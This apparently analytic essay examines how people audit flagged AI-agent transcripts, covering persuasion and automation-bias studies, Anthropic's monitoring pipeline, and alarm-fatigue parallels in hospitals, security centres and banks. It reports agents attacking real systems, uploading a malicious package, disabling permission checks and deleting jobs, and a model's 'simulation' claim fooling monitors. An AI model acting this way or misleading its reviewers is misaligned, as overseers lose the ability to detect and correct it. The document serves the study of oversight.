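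The largest persuasion experiments are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain who talked to language models about political issues. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and better prompts did so by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

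It's hard to infer much about audits from these political results. A voter who moves a few points along a scale of agreement hasn't made an error, since most political questions have no agreed answer. An auditor gives a verdict, so a small shift in opinion changes the outcome only if the case was already close. Auditors may be harder to sway because they can check claims against the record of what the agent did, and because doubting the agent is their job. But they may also be easier to sway, since people often have strong loyalties in politics and few auditors care deeply about the case they're reviewing. We therefore can't infer even whether an audit verdict is easier or harder to change than a political opinion.

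The loss of accuracy seems more relevant. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and an account with twenty factual claims takes much longer to check than one with two.

### When the machine's verdict comes first

Auditors often read an AI monitor's verdict or summary before they see what the agent did. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgment over one's own evidence, and it can be strong even among professionals. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside ratings presented as an AI system's. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when those ratings were correct, but only about 20% when they were wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

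One remedy is to have people commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so committing first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Anthropic's analysts often gave up preferences they had already stated, although in that case the agent had argued with them instead of only showing them a verdict.

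Explanations don't reliably help either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation helps an auditor only if spotting a flaw in a bad explanation is easier than judging the case directly.

People can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, whereas giving them contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

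That second mistake would be easy to make in an audit. If an agent's plausible account leads a monitor to give a run a low suspicion score and then reassures the auditor too, the auditor may think two independent checks have cleared the run, when both relied on that account.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a human or the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. For an audit team, this would mean letting software settle some flags alone and having people judge the others from the original transcript. This would protect the auditors' independence, but they would get through fewer cases because reading full transcripts takes time.

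### When AI help improves the verdict

Other experiments found large benefits from AI assistance, including one on work close to auditing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails that users have reported as phishing (attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money). Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent's ranking of the queue and its explanations of its verdicts both helped make analysts more efficient.

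Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the result is still strong evidence against hiding all AI explanations from reviewers. The important difference is probably that Microsoft's agent explains a stranger's email and gains nothing if the attack succeeds, while an agent that explains its own command is more like the email's sender, because it may gain from misleading the reviewer.

Separate critics can help with code as well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written programs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. In that experiment, people contributed mainly by removing false positives, which is also much of what an auditor does.

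Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. People were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for instance by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen's judges, who saw only one side, became less accurate as the model grew more convincing. Persuasion may be much less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

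An audit team could have a separate model argue that the agent's actions are harmful, and show that argument next to the agent's own account. Anthropic's researchers similarly suggest that agents present the arguments for both options. But if the same model writes both sides, both could leave out the same fact.

Debate did not help in an earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Parrish and colleagues gave people one written argument for each answer and found that the arguments didn't make them more accurate, but that short extracts from the passage did. Humans wrote the arguments, and neither side could reply to the other, so the result doesn't contradict Khan's. But it suggests that an auditor with five minutes might learn more from the ten most relevant lines of a transcript than from two essays about it.

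Wen and colleagues complain that few tests of AI assistance include subtle, misleading errors. An AI critic that finds ordinary bugs may do much worse on work that a model has learned to make convincing, which is where auditors would most need its help.

### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which trained auditors judge real flagged transcripts with and without the agent's explanation. Bono's trial gave trained analysts realistic work, but the emails they reviewed did not include an explanation from an agent that had done something wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used completed agent runs, but asked people whether the answers were correct rather than whether the actions were harmful.

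The missing experiment wouldn't have to be very large. To detect a fall in recognition from 70% to 52%, as with Wen's programs, researchers would need about 110 verdicts on harmful cases in each condition, using the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. Twenty auditors could provide these by judging 12 harmful cases each, half with the agent's explanation and half without. (The true number would be somewhat higher, because verdicts from one auditor, or on one case, tend to be alike.)

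The auditors would also have to judge many harmless cases. The agent often has a good reason for an odd command, so its explanations probably help auditors clear these cases quickly, and hiding the explanations could fill the queue with needless investigations. If the researchers measured only how much harm the auditors caught, they could overlook this extra work and recommend that companies hide the explanations.

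Two more conditions would be worth adding: a third, in which auditors see the agent's explanation only after giving a provisional verdict, and a fourth, in which a separate model argues for the opposite verdict. Real harmful transcripts are scarce, so most harmful cases would have to come from staged runs. A current model should write the explanations in those runs, because people who can see through an older model's excuses may still be fooled by a newer one's.

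## What has been published about human review of deployed AI agents

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about real audits is the figures companies release about their own. Anthropic has released the most, and its figures show how about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week are narrowed down to the roughly 50 that people read.

### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The pipeline has the same parts as in April: two transcript monitors, now running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, then a second-stage filter and a summarising tool that also summarises its own summaries. AI control researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories (records of individual agent runs) a week and pass on any that need further investigation.

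The figure of 100,000 flags comes from a separate Anthropic publication. Pistillo and colleagues combine it with the figure of 50 transcripts read by people, which is 0.05% of those flagged, or one in 2,000. Anthropic also reports that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. Pistillo and colleagues therefore estimate that people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts, or at most one in a million. These round numbers cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

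According to thezvi, the filter reduces false positives by a factor of about 185. At that rate, about 540 of the week's 100,000 flags would remain, and the summarising tool presumably then chooses 50 of them.

| Stage | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| All on the main internal platform | 50–100 million |
| Flagged by a monitor | about 100,000 |
| Left after the filter, if the 185-fold cut applies | about 540 |
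| Read by people | about 50 |

### Why 0.05% could be enough

Which 50 transcripts people read matters much more than the share they read, so a low share isn't a failure in itself. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts are harmful (an invented number). If the researchers picked their 50 at random, they would read one harmful transcript about every two years. If the filter and the summarising tool put all 20 at the top of the list, the researchers would read all 20 each week, plus 30 others.

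Anthropic's filter is somewhere in between. It also discards many real cases, and thezvi notes that it lost most of them in two of the company's tests. Suppose it discards 12 of the 20 harmful transcripts, leaving eight among about 548. If the researchers read 50 of these at random, they see an average of 0.7 harmful transcripts a week. If the summarising tool ranks the cases perfectly, they see all eight. Without a useful ranking, a team would have to read about ten times as many transcripts to do nearly as well.

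The last two steps therefore affect the outcome most in this example, and they are the ones Anthropic has tested least. Pistillo and colleagues quote its admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". If the researchers recognise 70% of the harmful transcripts they read, the pipeline catches between 0.5 and 5.6 of the 20 harmful transcripts each week, depending on the ranking, and knowing the monitors' catch rate to the nearest percentage point would not narrow that range.

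The summaries also matter because the agents' runs can be very long. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Nobody can closely read every record of that length, so the researcher must rely partly on the summary. If the summarising tool repeats the agent's excuse for a strange command, the researcher gets that excuse from a source that looks independent.

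The filter's losses matter more if they aren't random. Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk partly because, in thezvi's paraphrase, a model planning something catastrophic would have to think about it many times and would get caught at least once. If the filter discards 60% of harmful transcripts at random, it will discard all ten in a related set only 0.6% of the time. But if it has learned to treat that type of action as a common false alarm, it could discard all ten. Mythos Preview's two mass deletions of computing jobs look more like the second case, since the monitor flagged both and neither reached a person. Two cases aren't many, but they are a reason to test the filter on specific types of harm as well as measuring its average loss rate.

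### Actions that the monitors never read

Ranking can't help with transcripts that aren't monitored. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the Opus 4.8 monitor covers a quarter of the potentially consequential actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which an agent uses tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor would cover at best a few disconnected fragments of a long run.

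By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so these sampling rates are out of date. Wider coverage closes some of the gap but produces more flags, so people will review a smaller share of them unless they read more transcripts or the monitors become more precise.

Some agents weren't monitored at all. The same security blog describes an employee whose AI use the company didn't log, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this, so even unlimited auditing time wouldn't have settled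 the question.

An earlier failure stopped human review of suspicious conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and classifiers are supposed to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. During that period, the classifiers didn't run on the contractors' traffic, so about 50,000 people could use the models without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a single setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no suspicious exchange could reach a reviewer.

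This is a simple common cause failure, in which one setting disabled both the automated layer and the route to the human one. The case involved human contractors talking to a model, not an agent doing harm, but a monitor for agents could fail in the same way. The failure is also hard for auditors to notice, because their queue is empty both when the monitor is broken and when there is nothing to flag. Anthropic later had a model search the surviving transcripts. The model flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

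Human code review may be shrinking as well. In February, Anthropic described an engineer reviewing each change before it went into the shared code. thezvi infers from the August report, based on how Anthropic describes the automated reviewer, that a Claude model now does most of this work instead of people. If that's right, one of the four groups of people who could have caught the backup command in the first example now sees far fewer changes, and more depends on the researchers who read 50 trajectories a week.

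### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic gave Claude most of the work of auditing whether Anthropic's models had broken into other people's systems. The audit followed cybersecurity tests in which a model had to break into a practice target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and some models attacked real systems.

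Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three searches. The first, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it had an AI agent search them. The agent found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A scan of those transcripts then found a fourth incident, from January.

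Anthropic ran the search of 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier only after this. A coarse scan for web addresses and similar signs flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Nobody could have done this by hand, and the automated search was clearly better than not searching at all. But finding all four known incidents is only a small test of the search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result rules out little more than a very poor search. Anthropic's staff also knew what those four incidents looked like when they designed the search. An incident that left no web address or similar trace in the transcript would have been filtered out before Claude read anything.

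There is also evidence that Claude can be a poor judge of this kind of transcript. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. The classifier from its coding tool would have blocked two of the three. The new after-the-fact monitors, which read the model's reasoning, missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted that claim.

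Anthropic's own investigators had also relied on what Claude said. On 30 July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude regularly referred to the internet as simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript and changed the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

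This is the closest known event to a real case of the problem described in the previous section, in which one explanation misleads both a monitor and the people behind it. The match is imperfect because the investigators already knew that the model had done harm, but were wrong about why. They were also in a hurry, and they corrected themselves within six weeks. But the correction came from experiments on the model, which take far more work than reading a transcript. A researcher with 50 trajectories to review in a week is unlikely to run such experiments on many of them.

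### How long review takes

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days just after it deploys a model. That is fast enough to learn from an incident, but an agent running around the clock can do another 168 hours of work in a week.

The figure also covers only transcripts that someone reviewed, so it leaves out the cases that matter most. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out that an April incident went undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.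 That seems a fair criticism of the monitoring in place at the time, though Anthropic has since added more monitoring.

Pistillo and colleagues split the total delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. This split helps locate the delay in the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. Nearly nine tenths of the delay came in the two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the case.

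More auditors could have shortened only the three minutes between the flag and the review. The timeline doesn't show what took up the rest of the response time. The reviewer may have struggled to understand what the agent was doing, or may have lacked the authority to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues infer from another OpenAI incident report that staff are supposed either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, the response took five times as long as allowed.

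A company can avoid the risk of late review by pausing work until someone has checked it, but this delays the work. After its incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskiest were still paused pending manual review.

The most alarming figure about delay is hypothetical. Pistillo and colleagues imagine a surge of 5,000 flags, which human reviewers would need 100 weeks to clear at 50 cases a week. Meanwhile, agents could keep acting and setting off more flags.

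It's unclear how much faster staff could work in an emergency. Anthropic's researchers read fifty trajectories a week in normal times, and nobody has said that this is their limit. If each case took half an hour, 5,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, or about 60 people working for a week. A large AI company could find 60 people, though few of them would have practice at reading transcripts. They might not need to read every case, because flags from one incident probably have one cause, and the first few dozen could be enough to show what it was and which agents to stop.

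A surge of 5,000 flags might instead go unnoticed, whereas an overwhelmed team would at least know that something was wrong. The surge would add only 5% to an ordinary week's 100,000 flags, and if the filter cut it by the usual factor of 185, about 27 would be left. The 100-week calculation applies only if the flags are real and the filter lets them through.

### What users approve and reject

Outside the AI companies, the people who review an agent's actions are mostly its users. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent writes before it starts work.

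The 97% approval rate is weak evidence about safety, because the 3% of prompts that users refuse could include every dangerous command or none of them. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers let through most of the clearly dangerous commands, is much better evidence that users fail to catch them.

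The contrast with plans suggests that users don't accept whatever the agent puts in front of them. A plan comes before the work, when changing direction is easy, and it concerns what the user wants, which they know better than anyone else. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way and may concern a command the user has never seen before. Most rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous, though. Someone who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong software library has shown that they read it, but not that they would have spotted a security hole.

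Anthropic has also compared human approval with its blocking classifier. Among flagged sessions, it found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. On these figures alone, the classifier appears to have cut such harm by more than half.

But nobody randomly assigned users to one method or the other. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is more sensitive, so the same mistake does more damage. They may also be less experienced or use older versions of the tool. Some of these differences would make manual approval look worse than it is, but others could make it look better, for instance if cautious people both prefer manual approval and give their agents safer tasks.

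The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show which approach leads to less serious harm overall without the flag rates for both groups. Suppose, using invented rates, that monitors flag one in 1,000 manually approved sessions and three in 1,000 sessions under the classifier. Serious harm would then turn up in 6.3 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 under the classifier, a slight advantage for manual approval. The classifier loses its advantage whenever its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. A better test would be to switch a random half of willing users to the classifier and count serious harm in all sessions from both halves.

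Still, the figures agree with the experiment with the testers, in which the classifier did far better than people on the same commands, so it is more likely that at least part of the difference is real.

### METR's assessment

Almost everything above comes from companies describing their own systems. One of the few outside checks is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. It examines Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody had intended.

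Their best guess was that the conclusion is right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

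If the present arrangement is safe mostly because of what the models can't yet do, it will become less safe as they improve, unless the monitoring improves too. Reading 50 trajectories a week may be adequate for a model that can't hide much or do much damage, but inadequate for its successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they didn't watch the researchers at work or give them test cases. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an earlier exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring pipeline and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither exercise measured how often people recognise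 a harmful transcript when they read it.

### The missing numbers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed how many people review flagged transcripts, how many minutes they spend on each, or how often they are wrong. Without the first two numbers, even the figure of 50 a week is hard to interpret. It could mean one full-time researcher who spends 45 minutes on each case, or ten researchers who each spend most of a working day on a single case. With only one researcher, that person's blind spots and bad weeks would affect the review of everything the monitors catch. With ten, two people could read each case separately and still have half a day each.

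The error rate matters most, both how much harm auditors miss and how many harmless cases they escalate. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to measure missed harm by planting flaws. They also propose that companies separately report any flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise a company could announce that it resolves flags much faster without disclosing that people no longer review most of them.

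Companies can publish figures of this sort when they want to. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million user accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, but that is only a rough guide to how often the bans were wrong, since most banned users never appealed. The figure also doesn't cover harmful accounts that the company missed.

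Even a rough guide like this is harder to get for agents. A wrongly banned user has good reason to complain, and an engineer whose harmless agent is shut down will probably complain too. But when an auditor wrongly clears a harmful run, nobody involved has both the knowledge and the motive to object. The company learns of the mistake only if it looks for such mistakes or if the damage becomes apparent, as it did when the jobs vanished from the cluster.

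## Records from hospitals, security teams, banks and patent offices

Older professions have published many of the numbers that AI companies haven't. Nurses, security analysts, financial investigators and patent examiners have long had to judge more cases than they can study closely. Outside researchers have counted the cases, checked samples of them and observed what people did under pressure. The quality of this evidence varies a lot.

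### Nurses and bedside alarms

Monitors in an intensive care unit track each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 31 days across 77 beds in five units of a San Francisco hospital. They counted 2.56 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. About 382,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one roughly every four minutes.

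Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the stored recordings and found that 88.8% were false. Even the true alarms often needed no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill, 93% were for episodes too short to treat, leaving about a dozen for episodes long enough to treat.

This is strong evidence about volume, because it covers every patient and the checkers followed a written protocol. But it comes from one hospital with one make of monitor, and counts elsewhere differ widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts false alarms at 86% to 99.5%, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 15.3% were false and 70.8% were valid. Some of the difference probably comes from how studies define a false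 alarm, since a valid alarm can still need no action. In a week-long count described in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, staff judged 68% of 2,176 alarms false, had set off another 26% themselves by handling the patient or equipment, and changed treatment after only 5.5%.

Drew's figures also count only alarms from patient monitors. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted all the alarms in a coronary care unit over 40 hours. Patient monitors produced 227 of them. Infusion pumps, dialysis pumps, ventilators and heart-assist balloons produced the other 199, so counting only monitor alarms would have missed 47% of the total. A hospital may buy each of these devices separately and find its alarm rate acceptable, but the same nurses have to answer all the alarms.

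Ignoring a nuisance alarm can also switch off a safeguard. If interference on the heart trace lasts long enough, the monitors in Drew's study stop detecting all abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. They raise a technical alarm when this happens, but a tired nurse may take it for another false alarm.

It is harder to show that the alarm load makes nurses slower. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action, and nurses responded more slowly when they had faced more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would a busy shift, when sicker patients set off more alarms and keep the nurse at another bedside.

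The deaths are real, but the records don't show how many of them a quieter ward would have prevented. In 2010 a patient at a prestigious US hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher. But the count also includes alarms that someone had switched off or set wrongly. (Some staff may have switched them off because they were so often false.)

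### Nineteen seconds per alert

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. One of the most detailed public records of such a team's workload comes from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, where nine people protect a network with more than 17,000 active users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor produced between 2018 and 2022. Late in this period the centre began to block obvious attackers automatically, but about 13,764 alerts a day remained. If all nine people worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds for each alert.

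Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts from those later years (about 0.01%) came from successful attacks. Nearly all of these seem to come from one break-in in November 2021, which set off 1,101. A team that groups alerts by machine would find that attack easily, because the hijacked server raised 1,100 alerts in under four hours, compared with 0.14 for the average machine. The smaller attacks set off very few alerts, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the full four years.

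People also find attacks mostly while at work. The first alert about the 2021 break-in came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Across two decades of incidents at the centre, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. Flags about AI agents that run all night would face the same delay unless someone is awake to read them.

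About 49% of the later alerts were what security analysts call benign triggers, meaning the monitor correctly detected what it was built to detect, but there was a legitimate reason for the activity. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The 99% in their title is one analyst's estimate, and they found that it mostly referred to benign triggers.

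This distinction may explain why researchers disagree about how much false positives bother analysts. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed analysts who didn't see them as a significant problem. An analyst may not blame the tool for a benign trigger, but still has to spend time on it.

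Many flags on AI agents are probably of this kind. In the backup example, the monitor correctly identifies what the command does, so getting better at recognising risky commands wouldn't remove the flag. The monitor would need information about what the folder holds. Even the security team sometimes lacks such information. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois records, active on 573 days, was a test program that a team member had set up without documenting it.

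There is little direct evidence of how well analysts judge alarms. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of one security centre about real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification. Both missed attacks and false alarms judged to be real lower the 83% figure, so it isn't the share of attacks caught. The weak justifications are worrying because someone who is right for the wrong reason may be relying on a habit that would fail against a new kind of attack.

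### Two correct alarms at Target

In late 2013 attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the events from press reports and expert analyses. Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. From 30 November, its FireEye system flagged the same server, sending an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a version of their program for moving the stolen data out. The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December. FireEye could have deleted the program automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. Target says it learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

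Products from two different vendors had correctly flagged the same server, but one company's security staff failed to act on either warning. A third detector would probably have made no difference.

The evidence for blaming the volume of alerts is weak. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought Target's team might have taken the FireEye alert for a false positive if the system was raising alarms frequently, but they had no figures on how often it did. In testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 113-531*, Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, said that software reduced more than a billion log entries a day to a few hundred events for the security staff. Some of the intruders' activity was among those events, he said, and the staff evaluated it. If this account is right, the staff examined the evidence and misjudged it, and a larger audit budget might not have helped.

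Alahmadi and colleagues add that a team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Either person in an escalation chain can drop the case, which is not true of a second reading. If two people each independently recognise 70% of harmful cases, the chain passes on only 49%.

### Banks that cry wolf

US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions look like money laundering. The government can fine a bank for failing to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how this imbalance affects the reports.

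In the model, a bank that checks a transfer gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. It then decides whether to report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report. So the bank will report even a transfer that looks innocent if

chance that it is laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

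Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering, the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs the bank €100, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. A transfer that looks innocent still has a 0.11% chance of being laundering, so the bank will report these transfers too once the fine for unreported laundering exceeds about €1.8 million. Below that level, it reports only suspicious transfers, and 8.3% of its reports are correct. Above it, the bank reports every transfer and only 1% of its reports are correct, so they are no more useful to the government than transfers picked at random, even though the bank's signal is as accurate as before.

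A very low fine also fails, because it gives the bank no reason to check transfers. If checking a transfer costs €10, the fine in this example has to be at least €46,000.

The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder and is more likely to discover crimes that banks didn't report, so the same fine puts more pressure on banks to report. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, because each one makes all the others less useful.

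US records fit the model. The Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, raised its fines for failing to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But these are a few national trends over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases after the attacks of September 2001.

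Two studies of Italian banks reach different conclusions. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected and uninspected banks before and after the inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, mainly when the authorities had followed up with some action. Both high-quality and poor reports increased, so the pressure brought in useful information. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied the years after Italy asked banks to rely more on their own judgment, and concluded that false reports had probably increased while missed laundering had decreased.

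The first study has the stronger design, because it includes a comparison group and measures quality directly. The second infers the fall in missed laundering from a model, because nobody can count what banks failed to report. The results don't really conflict, since pressure can produce more good reports and more bad ones at once. The extra reports help investigators who have time to read them all, but can hurt those who don't.

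### Whether monitor builders have the same incentive

A team that builds an AI monitor could easily end up in the banks' position. The company will want an explanation if a harmful run gets past the monitor, but if the monitor flags a thousand harmless runs, the auditors do the extra work and the monitor's catch rate does not fall.

Human analysts in computer security already do something similar. Staff at firms that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts tend to raise too many alarms with customers as a precaution. They described pressure to avoid fines or looking incompetent.

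With several monitors, each team also has a reason to ignore the harm its flags do to the others. In the earlier example with three independent monitors, runs flagged by only one monitor were much less likely to be harmful than the average flagged run. If auditors choose cases at random, adding one of these runs to the audit queue lowers the number of harmful runs they find, but it can only improve the catch rate of the monitor that flagged the run.

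The incentive to over-report should be weaker for monitors that block actions, because users will complain when a harmless command fails. It should be strongest for monitors that only flag, because an auditor's wasted half hour is much less visible. Companies can also avoid the worst result in Takáts's model, since that result depends on banks being unable to say in a short report how suspicious a transfer is. An AI monitor can pass on a suspicion score and the whole transcript. If the scores are reasonably accurate, auditors can ignore low-scoring flags, and over-reporting does little damage.

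A company could also adopt Takáts's fee much more easily than a government could, by charging each monitor's team for the audit time its false positives use. The risk is that teams would overcorrect and discard real cases too. Anthropic's second-stage filter discards many real cases along with the false ones, which suggests that its builders take auditors' time into account and may even protect it too much.

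### Patent examiners with less time

None of the evidence so far isolates the effect of time pressure on judgment. The closest thing to a causal estimate comes from patent examination. A patent examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions that would make it invalid, and grants or rejects it. The US patent office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application and allows fewer after each promotion, because it assumes experienced examiners work faster. Examiners at the highest grade get roughly half as long as junior examiners for the same kind of application.

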